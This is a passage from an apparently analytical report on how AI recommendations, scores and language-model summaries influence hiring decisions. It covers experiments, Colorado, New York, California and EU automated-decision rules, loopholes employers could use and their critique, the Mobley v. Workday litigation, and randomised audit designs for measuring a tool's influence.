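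| Severe bias towards others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The 90 per cent figure means that in nine scenarios out of ten, both of the applicants the AI recommended got an interview. It does not mean that 90 per cent of the chosen applicants were White, because neither group could get more than two of the three places. For well-paid jobs, severe bias in the AI's recommendations shifted the result by about 40 percentage points in either direction from what people chose without AI.

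The experiment probably shows close to the largest effect a recommendation can have. The researchers chose four qualified résumés that were as similar in quality as possible, so participants could follow the AI without rejecting a better applicant. A clearly stronger applicant would be harder to pass over. The AI also never recommended the unqualified applicant, so participants never had to decide whether to follow obviously bad advice. They received the same pay whatever they chose, and most had little or no experience of hiring. But recruiters do face near-ties, especially when hundreds of people apply for one job, and Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute per qualified résumé to match the time pressure of real screening.

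Having a low opinion of the tool did little to protect participants from its influence. For well-paid jobs, those who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants when the AI was severely biased towards non-White applicants. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. The researchers suggest that people notice a stereotypical bias more easily, and cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on advice once they saw that it was biased. A recruiter's sincere statement that the software didn't affect their choices is therefore weak evidence that it didn't, although in some conditions the statement would have been nearly true.

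Wilson and colleagues note that earlier hiring studies, including *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* from 2022, found conflicting results on whether people amplify or reduce a model's bias.

### Deciding first, and seeing the tool's reasons

One of the two standards Colorado proposed in August would let a deployer rebut the presumption of influence by showing that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people acting as hiring managers decide in that order. Participants saw each applicant as a short set of ratings from 1 to 5. They studied ten past hiring decisions, decided whether to hire the applicant, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct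 answer.

For the first 20 applicants, the participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. They also randomly assigned participants to see the AI's recommendation alone, with brief reasoning, or with extensive reasoning.

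| Reasoning shown | Agreement when both had the same information | Agreement when people knew more | Accuracy gained from the extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The fall from 88.7 to 77.3 per cent shows that people discount advice when they know what it leaves out. The social workers in Colorado similarly knew that their score did not take the latest report into account. Recruiters seldom have such knowledge, because the software usually processes the same CV they read and nobody has told them what it ignores.

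Showing people the AI's reasoning weakened this healthy distrust. When people knew more than the AI, those who saw brief reasoning agreed with it four percentage points more often and used their own knowledge less. The length of the reasoning made no detectable difference. The groups differed only in what the screen displayed, so the reasoning must have changed at least four in every hundred decisions.

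A company that adds explanations to its scores could therefore make reviewers look better informed while increasing the tool's influence on them. That influence isn't always bad. In the half of the experiment where people and the AI had the same information, the AI was more accurate by design, and the extra agreement slightly improved people's answers. The extra agreement did harm when reviewers had knowledge that should have outweighed the AI's recommendation.

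The AI's reasoning still affected participants' final decisions, even though they had made an initial decision before seeing it. But Chen and colleagues had every participant decide first, so their study cannot show how much this reduces the AI's influence. Comparing their results with those of Wilson and colleagues, who showed the advice alongside the résumés, would not show this either, because Chen and colleagues used a task with correct answers, while Wilson and colleagues used equally qualified applicants.

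Showing a recommendation only after someone has given a first answer can also change behaviour, because it makes reliance visible. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which online workers labelled images, saw a recommendation from a model that was right 85 per cent of the time, and could then change their answer. This design lets an employer see how often advice changes a choice, and workers can tell that someone is keeping track. A recruiter might therefore stick with a first answer to avoid looking dependent on the software. An employer that manages staff as naviHealth allegedly did could instead lead recruiters to switch to the software's answer.

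There is less evidence on whether a score influences recruiters more than a ranking does. Wilson and colleagues tested only recommendations, and they list scores among the formats that still need testing. For each applicant, a participant either saw a recommendation or did not. Kentucky's bail data are still the better guide to what happens when a recommendation is added to a risk class.

### Recruiters who skip the list

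Working recruiters sometimes ignore recommendations altogether. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studies the Danish job site Jobindex, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023, a program has shown them a list of suggested candidates for each job before they start searching. Recruiters can accept people from the list, add others, or skip it and search by hand. Their choice often depends on how difficult the job seems and which industry it is in.

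The recommendations have no influence on a job's shortlist if the recruiter never looks at them. That is good evidence for businesses that say an optional tool can really be optional. But it would be hard to measure the tool's influence by comparing jobs where recruiters skipped the list with jobs where they used it, because recruiters choose which to skip. If they consult the list mainly for jobs that are hard to fill, the shortlists for the two groups would have differed even without the tool.

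Jobindex also trained the program on recruiters' responses to its suggestions. A tool that learns what recruiters like will agree with them more often over time, even if it never changes anyone's mind. A regulator who saw agreement rise from 60 to 80 per cent over a year could not tell whether the recruiters had become less independent or the program had become better at imitating them.

### Colorado's two exclusions for summaries

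A language model can also help a recruiter without naming a preferred candidate, by summarizing a four-page CV or an hour-long interview in a paragraph. Two provisions of Colorado's 2026 Act address this kind of use, and they are hard to reconcile.

The first excludes a tool from the definition of ADMT if an individual uses it "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for "human review of administrative processing". The Act's duties only apply to ADMT, so they don't apply to such a tool, however much it influences a decision. A manager choosing a new employee is arguably not reviewing administrative processing, so most hiring summaries would fall outside this exclusion. If "of" is a typo for "or", the exclusion covers them.

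Under the second provision, even if a tool is ADMT, using it to summarise, organise or present information for human review is not a consequential decision, provided the system produces no "score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction, or other inference" that materially influences the outcome. Suppose an employer's recruiting platform scores applicants for some jobs and only summarises their CVs for others. The platform as a whole isn't used solely to summarise, but the employer could rely on the second provision for the jobs without scores.

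The meaning of "other inference" matters here because almost any summary contains some conclusion. In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed defining it, in both of its alternative standards, as "any opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion reached by the ADMT". The definition formally applied only to the rule on material influence, but it would be strange for the same phrase to mean something different in the Act's exclusion.

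Both standards also repeated that the output of a tool used solely to summarise is not the output of an ADMT, so it cannot materially influence a decision. This leaves a way around the definition, because a company can argue that describing a person's strengths is part of summarising, so its tool is never ADMT and nobody needs to ask whether it reached an opinion. The attorney general can answer that a tool which characterises people does more than summarise. That reading seems better, because otherwise a company could avoid the condition in the second exclusion by citing the first.

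Businesses have good reasons to want some exclusion. Without one, an employer might have to notify every applicant because a manager used software to translate a reference or tidy up interview notes. Summaries can also include information that a résumé lacks. According to *Better Together: Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, reports on AI interviews may help most when employers hire junior technical staff, because résumés reveal little about these applicants.

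EPIC and two other consumer groups accept part of this case in *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026). They agree that using ChatGPT to summarise should not automatically bring a company under the Act, but they want the rules to make clear that the company loses the exclusion if it has ChatGPT produce a score or prediction and uses that in a decision. This is sensible because the same general chatbot can write a neutral summary and rate an applicant.

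### One CV, three summaries

Suppose the Denver wholesaler stops using scores, and a language model summarises each CV for its recruiter instead. An applicant for the supervisor's job has worked in three warehouses, for 14, 11 and 16 months. In the latest job the applicant ran a night shift of twelve people. The CV also lists stock control and a forklift licence. The model could write any of these:

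| Type | Summary | Likely position under the Act and the August draft |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Three warehouse jobs, of 14, 11 and 16 months. Ran a night shift of twelve in the latest. Stock control; forklift licence." | Excluded |
| Selective | "Three warehouse employers, none for longer than 16 months. Stock control; forklift licence." | Probably excluded |
| Characterising | "Warehouse worker with limited leadership experience and a pattern of short stays. Forklift licence." | Probably covered if it materially influences the decision |

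These answers assume that the first exclusion applies to hiring. If it does not, the neutral and selective summaries can still qualify for the second.

The characterising summary contains two judgements. "Limited leadership experience" is an opinion about whether running a shift of twelve counts for much, and "a pattern" suggests that the short stays reveal something about the person. If the recruiter reads the summary before rejecting the applicant, the draft presumption would probably apply. The wholesaler could try to rebut it by showing that the recruiter also read the CV.

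The selective summary leaves out the night shift, which might have won the applicant an interview, but every statement in it is true and anyone could check it against the CV. Leaving something out does imply a conclusion about its importance, as the attorney general could argue, but every summary leaves things out, including the neutral one. Counting all selection as inference would therefore make both exclusions nearly useless.

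Standard 1 included a test that would suit this case well, which was whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output. But that test, like the presumption, applies only to ADMT. If the selective summary qualifies for the first exclusion, the test can't be used to check whether the recruiter opened the CV.

Either of the last two summaries could lead a recruiter to reject the applicant. The characterising summary provides a ready-made reason for rejection, but it also shows that the CV contains something about leadership, which a careful recruiter might check. Because the selective summary leaves out the night shift, the recruiter has no prompt to look for it, cannot give it weight, and might sincerely believe that software had no influence on the decision.

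Under the draft, the wholesaler's supplier therefore has a reason to remove opinions from its summaries without making them more complete. The supplier could add a one-line instruction telling the model to avoid adjectives. That might turn the third summary into the second, and the wholesaler would then not have to notify the applicant, even though the summary still left out the night shift.

### Whether recruiters check the original

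The selective summary does less damage if the recruiter also reads the CV. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI in hiring, between September and December 2025. Most said they remained in control. One director of recruitment said their company did not use AI to make any "real decisions in hiring".

Their accounts of daily work suggest otherwise. One recruiter had software summarise every interview, then passed the summary to the hiring manager. A full transcript existed, but the recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review it. Another asked a bot to summarise a candidate's experience with large corporate clients and copied the answer into the candidate's scorecard. A third did not feel the need to double-check an AI filter's rejections.

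Some of these uses would fall outside Colorado's summarising exclusions. One recruiter asked ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description and called the answer "a helpful tip". The percentage is a score even if the recruiter calls it a tip, so EPIC's proposed clarification would cover it.

Any of these laws would be harder to apply to other uses of AI. Recruiters had AI write the job requirements, the interview questions and the rubrics for marking the answers. If a model puts "five years with one employer" in a rubric, it disadvantages the warehouse applicant before it processes the CV. Colorado's proposed presumption would not apply, because it covers only outputs about the individual concerned, and a rubric is used for every applicant.

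The interviews show how such influence could arise but not how common it is. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people through LinkedIn and interviewed 19 of them, plus three found through personal contacts. People who agree to talk about AI for an hour may be unusually keen on it or unusually worried about it. The recruiters described their work from memory, and the researchers did not watch them work or compare their decisions with the original files.

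### What models change when they summarise

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how four language models altered 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews when summarising them. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.9 per cent of cases on average.

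Most of these changes were modest. The models often made positive product reviews or negative news interviews neutral. Reversals between positive and negative occurred in about 2 to 4 per cent of the product reviews, depending on the model, and in less than 1 per cent of the interviews. These figures also depend on the labelling model, which can mislabel tone.

To test whether summaries favoured the start of a text, the researchers divided each original into thirds and measured the summary's similarity to each. They counted a summary as skewed if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle, on a scale where 1 means identical. About 6 per cent of summaries were skewed. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), included a different set of models and found more of both problems, with changes of tone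 in 26.4 per cent of cases and skewed coverage in 10.1 per cent.

Neither measure applies straightforwardly to job applications. Nearly all CVs are positive in tone, so a shift from positive to neutral may remove only the applicant's self-promotion. CVs also usually start with the most recent job, which may deserve extra attention. But if a summary of an interview transcript concentrates on the first third, it could miss the candidate's best answer. The test might not detect a single missing fact, such as the night shift, because the rest of the summary could still closely resemble the whole CV.

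The models, which included GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3, were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may well summarise more faithfully, but to leave out the right things, they would still need information about what the recruiter considers important.

A model's bias may also differ between its text and its numbers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) gave five language models versions of the same résumés that differed only in details suggesting the candidate's identity. The models estimated a salary, ranked ten suitable job titles and wrote a short rationale for each candidate. Findings about bias differed among the three kinds of output. An audit of scores, like New York's, could therefore miss a bias that appears only in the written rationale.

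### How summaries affect readers' choices

Alessa and colleagues in San Diego also recruited 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios, or AI summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for those who read the originals. The university describes the summary readers as 32 per cent more likely to say they would buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62 per cent in relative terms.

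That is a large effect, but the researchers had picked examples in which the summary changed the tone drastically, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the study, the models reversed the tone of only 2 to 4 per cent of reviews. If a 32-point effect applied only to those reviews, it would change about one purchase in a hundred overall. Smaller changes of tone might add to this, but the experiment did not measure them.

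A low average should affect how a regulator thinks about a tool, but it would not help an applicant whose CV was among the few that a model got badly wrong. A recruiter who receives 2,000 summaries a year might make the same decision in nearly every case with the full file, yet 20 people could still lose an interview because of the summaries. None of the 20 would know to complain, and the deployer could truthfully say that its summaries rarely change a decision.

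The effect could be smaller or larger in hiring than in shopping. A shopper can return a disappointing headlamp, so it is reasonable to trust a summary. A recruiter has more reason to be careful, may have to defend the choice, and can usually open the CV, whereas the shoppers who saw a summary had no original to compare it with. But recruiters with hundreds of files have less time for each, and Surati's interviews suggest that many don't open the transcript, which leaves them in much the same position as the shoppers.

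Studies of opinion suggest similar effects, but their settings are not much closer to hiring. Alessa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Abels and others in which altered headlines affected how groups of people made decisions. Headlines are short and readers expect them to be slanted, whereas a recruiter may treat a CV summary as a neutral record.

None of these experiments gave recruiters different summaries of the same applicant and counted how many offered an interview. Until someone does, the shopping study supports only a limited claim about hiring, which is that readers will often choose differently if a summary reverses the impression the original would have given and they don't look at the original. We still don't know how often a true but selective summary would keep the warehouse applicant from getting an interview.

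## Six design changes tested on one hiring process

A company receives 1,000 applications for a trainee post. Its software marks 200 of them "advance" and 800 "reject". A recruiter opens the 200 files marked "advance" and invites 50 people to interview, but nobody opens the other 800.

Suppose the company hires in New York City, Los Angeles, Denver and Paris, and wants to keep using the software while avoiding the duties imposed by laws on automated decisions. It could change what the software shows, what other factors count in the decision, who signs off on it, who supplies the tools or what the contract states. Only some of these changes would affect who gets an interview, because the rest would change only the paperwork.

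### The 800 unopened files

As it stands, the process meets every trigger. The company relies solely on the output to reject the 800, which meets New York's test, and no human takes part in rejecting them, which meets California's. Colorado's presumption applies because the output kept those files from the recruiter and the outcome matches the output. Article 22 of the GDPR covers rejections made without human intervention, and the AI Act lists recruitment tools as high-risk.

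The company can still report a flattering override rate. The recruiter turned down 150 of the 200 people marked "advance", so if that mark means "interview", the recruiter overrode 75 per cent of the tool's positive recommendations. But the software alone rejected 800 of the 950 people who got no interview, or 84 per cent, and the recruiter overrode none of those rejections.

Reading 200 files carefully does not help the other 800 applicants, whose treatment usually determines the legal position for all 1,000. The company has to give notice before it knows whom the tool will reject, so in practice it must notify everyone. New York's audit also covers the whole tool.

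Reading the 800 files for two minutes each would take about 27 hours and cost roughly $1,070 at $40 an hour. A company could afford that for one post, but filling fifty such posts a year would cost more than $53,000, the kind of expense the company bought the software to avoid.

### A score, a colour or a summary

The smallest change is to replace the verdict with a score or a green, amber or red band. The recruiter sorts the list by score and opens the top 200. If the old verdicts came from the same score, these are the same 200 people as before.

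For the 800 applicants, this change does not take the process outside any of the four jurisdictions' tests. The company can argue, with some merit, that the recruiter, not the software, chose to stop at 200. A recruiter with a free afternoon might go on to number 300, which a screen full of "reject" labels would discourage, but that would not help the applicant in 640th place. Kentucky's bail data suggest that removing a recommendation reduces a tool's influence but leaves much of it in place.

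Under Colorado's October draft, a company can use consistently applied cut-offs as evidence against the presumption. These cut-offs are presumably requirements such as a forklift licence. If a cut-off on the software's own score counted, a company could rebut the presumption in the cases where the software decided the most.

Scores leave good evidence for an audit. The system stores each one and can record which files the recruiter opened, so an auditor can see whether the recruiter stopped reading abruptly at position 200 or at the edge of the green band.

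A written summary is more likely to escape the laws. The recruiter reads 1,000 short paragraphs, which takes about four hours at 15 seconds each, and opens the 200 CVs that sound best. A person now considers something about every applicant, which nobody did before. A paragraph without a rating is probably outside New York's rule, and Colorado's law excludes many summaries that contain no opinions. Under the AI Act, the supplier could claim the exemption for preparatory tasks, but under the European Commission's draft guidelines the exemption would not apply if the summary determines who gets an interview.

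Under California's rule, a reviewer counts as involved only after analysing the output and other relevant information, but for 800 applicants the recruiter read only the summary. Read literally, the rule treats those refusals as decisions without human involvement, even though a human made every one. The company would reply that a summary doesn't replace anybody's decision, and a court might well agree.

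Nobody has measured whether recruiters choose more independently with summaries than with verdicts. Of the six changes, this one also leaves the poorest record for an auditor. It contains no number to compare with the outcomes, and the auditor would need the summaries, the original CVs and the instructions given to the model, any of which the company may have deleted.

### More criteria

New York's weighting test gives the company a reason to add criteria, but only criteria applied at the first stage help. Counting the interview wouldn't help, because 950 applicants never had one and the software's output would still be the only criterion for the 800.

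Suppose the company gives all 1,000 people a short skills test and a mark for relevant experience. The software's score counts for 30 per cent of the total and the other two for 35 per cent each, and the recruiter opens the 200 files with the highest totals. The company probably no longer needs New York's audit. The department could argue that the company relies solely on the total, which is itself an output, but it is unclear whether a plain weighted sum counts as a covered tool.

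Unlike the hotel that moved a score from 40 to 33 per cent, this company has greatly reduced the software's influence. If the three criteria are unrelated and equally spread, about 110 of the 200 files the recruiter opens will belong to different people. If each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, about 70 will. An auditor can check this by running the formula again without the software's score.

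The change helps the company much less elsewhere. Colorado's October draft lets the company argue that the other factors played a significantly larger role. That argument is plausible if the factors count together (70 per cent against 30) but weak if they count separately. The company gains nothing in California or under Article 22, because a formula with three criteria still rejects 800 people without anyone reading their files.

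### A reviewer with authority to overrule

The company could instead send the list of 800 refusals to a manager who has real authority to restore anyone, but nothing in the list would prompt the manager to use it. If the manager approves the list without opening a file, the situation is the same as the housing clerk's with forty refusals, and all the laws still apply.

Suppose the manager opens 40 of the files, picked at random, and restores three people. This suggests that the tool is rejecting about 60 people whom the manager would want to see, although such a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. Nothing changes for the other 760. Because the log records which 40 files the manager opened, the company cannot easily present this as a review of all 800.

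Legislators have often relied on this kind of safeguard. According to Crootof and colleagues, Ben Green compiled more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, while others require "meaningful" oversight. Green objects that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for, so the policies make a faulty tool look safe. He would shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution that adopts the tool. The child welfare studies suggest that his criticism doesn't always hold for reviewers who have time and separate information, but it fits a manager facing 800 names.

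Crootof and colleagues add that liability rules can encourage an organisation to include a human who will "absorb" the legal consequences if something goes wrong. The manager who approved the list may be the only person named on it.

### Several tools or vendors

One vendor's program could extract facts from the CVs, a second could compare them with the job description, and a third could assess the applicants' written answers. The company would add up three equally weighted scores and open the top 200 files.

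This exposes a weakness in New York's test. No single score is the sole basis for a refusal, and none outweighs the others, so the law, read literally, covers none of the three tools, even though software alone rejected 800 people. The department would presumably treat the three as one tool, but its rule doesn't expressly allow this.

California's rules still apply, because no human takes part in the refusals, and under the European draft guidelines the programs would be assessed together. In Colorado, the employer's position is much the same as before, but the law may not cover some of its suppliers. The Colorado General Assembly excluded narrow data-processing functions that neither generate an inference about a person nor materially influence the decision, which might cover the program that extracts facts. A supplier is also not a "developer" if a customer builds its component into a covered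 tool without the supplier's actual knowledge. That rule is fair to a firm that sells general software, but it gives suppliers a reason not to ask customers what they are building.

Splitting the work does not by itself reduce the software's combined influence, and each vendor holds logs for its own step, so an auditor has to combine them to learn why the recruiter never saw a particular file. Crootof and colleagues cite Reuben Binns and Michael Veale on a similar gap in Article 22, which seemed to cover only the final step in a chain of decisions. The SCHUFA judgment has since narrowed that gap.

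### A clause in the contract

The cheapest change is to add a sentence to the vendor's contract stating that the output is for information only and must not decide who gets an interview. The recruiter keeps using the output as before. New York's and California's tests depend on how the company uses the output, so the clause does not help the company. It may even hurt, because it is evidence that the company knew of the risk and ignored it.

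The vendor gains more, because Colorado's Act requires a developer to make disclosures only for uses that it marketed, configured or contracted for. A vendor of scores could argue that its tool was not configured for rejecting applicants, but that argument is hard to make for a tool that prints "reject" beside 800 names.

Under the AI Act, a customer who changes a system's intended purpose can become its provider and take on a provider's heavier duties. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, point out that this rule rewards providers for being "unimaginative about downstream use cases". An auditor can compare the contract with the sales brochure, the default settings and the recruiter's log. If those three contradict the contract, the mismatch is evidence against the vendor as well.

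### The changes compared

The table shows whether each law applies to the 800 refusals once its duties take effect, based on Colorado's October draft and the Commission's draft guidelines. In the last row, the recruiter sees the verdicts but analyses every file.

| Process | New York City | California | Colorado | European Union | Tool's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score or colour band | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies | Probably falls a little |
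| Written summary | Probably escapes | Disputed | Probably escapes if it contains no opinions | Disputed | Unknown |
| More criteria, with the score weighing least | Probably escapes | Applies | Arguable | Applies | Falls |
| Reviewer who opens none of the 800 files | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies | Hardly changes |
| Three tools with equal weight | Escapes on a literal reading | Applies | Applies to the employer; some vendors may escape | Applies | Little or no change |
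| Contract clause | Applies | Applies | Applies to the employer; the vendor may escape | Applies to the employer; the vendor may escape some duties | No change |
| Recruiter analyses all 1,000 files | Depends on the weight of the output | Escapes if the recruiter is qualified | Probably escapes | AI Act applies; Article 22 depends on how closely the recruiter follows the tool | Probably falls |

A deployer acting in good faith has two reasonable choices. It can pay for the 27 hours of reading, preferably with the verdicts hidden until the recruiter has written down a first view. Or it can accept that the laws apply, post the notice, commission the audit and answer the people who ask. It can also honestly reduce the number of applications to read by stating minimum requirements in the advertisement and applying them first, since an applicant rejected for lacking a licence can see the reason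 and dispute it.

### Evasion, or the response the law invites

Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent and makes economic sense. In one of their examples, seed producers facing European rules on genetically modified crops used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that were not technically "genetically modified".

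Splitting one score into three to avoid New York's audit fits this definition of avoision well. The contract clause and the reviewer who opens no files don't fit it, because they don't satisfy the letter of the laws. An employer that relies on them and sends no notices is breaking the law. Analysing all 1,000 files isn't avoision either, because it gives applicants the human judgement that the laws are meant to protect.

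Their work is mostly predictions. They acknowledge that there is little documentation so far of firms getting around the AI Act, and they rely on older cases from other fields. But the incentive to avoid the Act is considerable. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. They also note that Workday, a large supplier of recruiting software, was proposing policies that would cover AI only where it was a "controlling" factor in a decision, and a company that gets such a narrow rule enacted has less need to redesign anything.

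One argument that these redesigns are legitimate is that regulators chose the legal thresholds deliberately. An employer that reads the files, or adds a skills test that outweighs the score, has done what the rule rewards. A critic who calls that evasion has to appeal to an intention that the regulators decided not to write down. Yew and colleagues concede that loopholes can sometimes produce socially useful innovation, and a skills test that finds good trainees with poor CVs would be an example.

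However, a regulator who sets a threshold is usually trying to separate strong influence from weak, and can't foresee every way a company could stay below it without changing the AI's influence. When the same 800 files stay closed for the same reason, the applicants lose their notice and get nothing in exchange. They also can't object, because only the company knows that it changed the process.

The second argument is stronger wherever the redesign leaves the tool's influence intact. If a legislator offers an exemption in return for human judgement, an employer keeps its side of the bargain by having someone exercise that judgement, not just sign off on the tool's recommendation. Its motive doesn't matter. On this view, the added skills test is a fair response to New York's law and the three-way split is not, although both may be equally lawful.

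Legislators could close some of these routes. Yew and colleagues recommend clarifying that a system stays within the AI Act when a firm adds a "veneer" of human involvement or ordinary software, and having independent third parties assess risks. For hiring, a simpler rule would treat any refusal as automated if no qualified person opened the applicant's file, which access logs could prove. This rule would defeat the colour band, the empty review, the three-way split and the contract clause. However, staff could get around it by opening each file for three seconds, and it would not cover a recruiter who reads every file with the score in view and follows it.

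### Discrimination law and *Mobley v. Workday*

An employer that escapes all these tests is still subject to discrimination law. The most important American case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, one at 1:55 in the morning.

Workday argues that its customers make the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to pursue the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She wrote that an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" could gut discrimination law (quoted in Golden, 2024). The law firm Seyfarth notes that she contrasted Workday's software with simpler tools that do not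 reject or advance applicants. She rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. The suit continues on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group.

In May 2025 she let applicants over 40 join a collective action against Workday. She did so because the effect of Workday's system on them was a common question whatever weight each employer gave its recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Cutting a score's weight to 33 per cent would therefore not have kept an employer's applicants out of the case at that stage. She also thought a low score could count as a recommendation, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, so replacing "reject" with a number may achieve little.

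Workday lost several more arguments in 2026. In January, according to HR Dive, it argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, but the judge disagreed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June she had allowed nationwide claims under California law because Workday allegedly took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters.

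In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them bring a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says it "made none of the decisions", that two different companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

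A list of rejections cannot show whether Workday's software made rejection more likely for older applicants, because most applications fail with or without it. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 as more than 356 million applications and 27 million offers, or about 13 applications for every offer. This weakens one of Workday's arguments, that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

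The arguments about separate features and customer settings are more serious, because these redesigns can help a company in a discrimination case. The law still covers the employer, but applicants have a harder time proving which program scored them and what difference that made.

Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Colorado's 2026 Act has a similar rule for any ADMT, including tools below the trigger. It also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so a vendor cannot use its contract to pass its share of the liability to the employer.

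But the Colorado Act also uses its trigger to limit developers' liability under discrimination law. Under its liability section, a developer is liable only to the extent that its tool materially influenced the decision in a use the developer intended or contracted for. Another clause preserves any separate liability under state law, so courts will have to decide how much the limit protects developers.

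### Credit reporting and negligence

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act has a much broader trigger than most decision laws. An employer that buys a background report from a company that assembles such information must give the applicant a copy before refusing the job "in whole or in part" because of it, even if the report carried little weight. The federal law probably doesn't cover software that an employer runs only on the CVs it received, but it may apply if a vendor adds outside data about applicants. Splitting the work among vendors could therefore create duties as well as avoid them. For lending, Colorado's Act accepts the notices that federal credit laws already require, provided they also contain what Colorado's Act requires.

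Negligence law has no threshold for automation. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and caused foreseeable harm. In Colorado Lawyer, Rick Wagner argues that calling a tool "advisory" does not settle any of these questions. Under Colorado law, a later act, such as an employee following the tool's output, generally does not excuse the defendant if it was foreseeable. The insurer in Wagner's hypothetical could foresee that busy staff would follow its tool. The court then has to decide whether reliance on the tool was a substantial factor in the harm. Colorado's 2024 Act also used "substantial factor" for its trigger, but a negligence claimant has to prove actual harm.

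Wagner represents injured people, and the article makes an argument that courts have mostly not yet tested on modern AI. The argument is more useful to a patient whose condition worsened after an insurer stopped paying for care than to the 800 applicants. An employer does not normally owe strangers a duty of care when deciding whom to interview, and negligence law does not usually compensate people for losing a chance at a job.

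## What auditors could measure

A patient who sues over an insurer's refusal has to show that the software contributed to it, and an employer that wants to stay outside Colorado's Act may have to show that its software made little difference. Neither can show this from a list of scores and decisions, because the list doesn't include what reviewers would have decided without the scores. The most direct way to find out is to hide the score from reviewers in a random sample of cases and compare their decisions with those in the remaining cases.

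### A trial with 2,000 applicants

Auditors could measure the output's influence on decisions about a group of people with similar outputs, such as everyone the software scored below 50. The influence is p1 − p0, where p1 is the share of the group that reviewers reject when they see the output, and p0 is the share they reject when the software generates the output but doesn't show it to them. The software has to score everyone, including applicants whose scores reviewers won't see, because otherwise the auditor couldn't tell which of those applicants belong in the group.

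Suppose an employer has 2,000 low-scored applicants. The software shows reviewers the scores of 1,000, picked at random, and hides the rest. Reviewers reject 820 of the applicants whose scores they see and 640 of the others, so the influence is 82 − 64 = 18 percentage points. Some of that difference could be due to chance. The standard error is the square root of (0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 1,000) + (0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.9 points, so the 95 per cent interval is 18 ± 1.96 × 1.9, or about 14 to 22 points.

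When reviewers can see the scores, they agree with them for 82 per cent of applicants. The scores' influence is much smaller, at 18 points, because reviewers would have rejected most of these applicants anyway.

The auditor has to measure high-scored applicants separately. If a low score raises the rejection rate by 18 points and a high score lowers it by 18, the average change across two groups of equal size is zero, even though the score greatly affects both.

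A filter needs a slightly different trial because recruiters never see the people it removes. An auditor could take 100 of the 800 files that the trainee scheme's software rejected and mix them, unmarked, into the recruiter's pile. None of these applicants would otherwise have had an interview, so if the recruiter invites ten of them, the filter's influence on the group is about 10 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 17. At two minutes a file, the extra reading takes less than three and a half hours.

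In hiring, the two halves of a trial can also affect each other. If the recruiter has a fixed number of interviews, applicants with hidden scores may take places from applicants with visible low ones. The 18 points would then overstate the difference between using the tool for everyone and not using it at all. The employer could avoid this by showing all scores for some vacancies and none for others, but it would need many vacancies.

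### How many decisions the score changed

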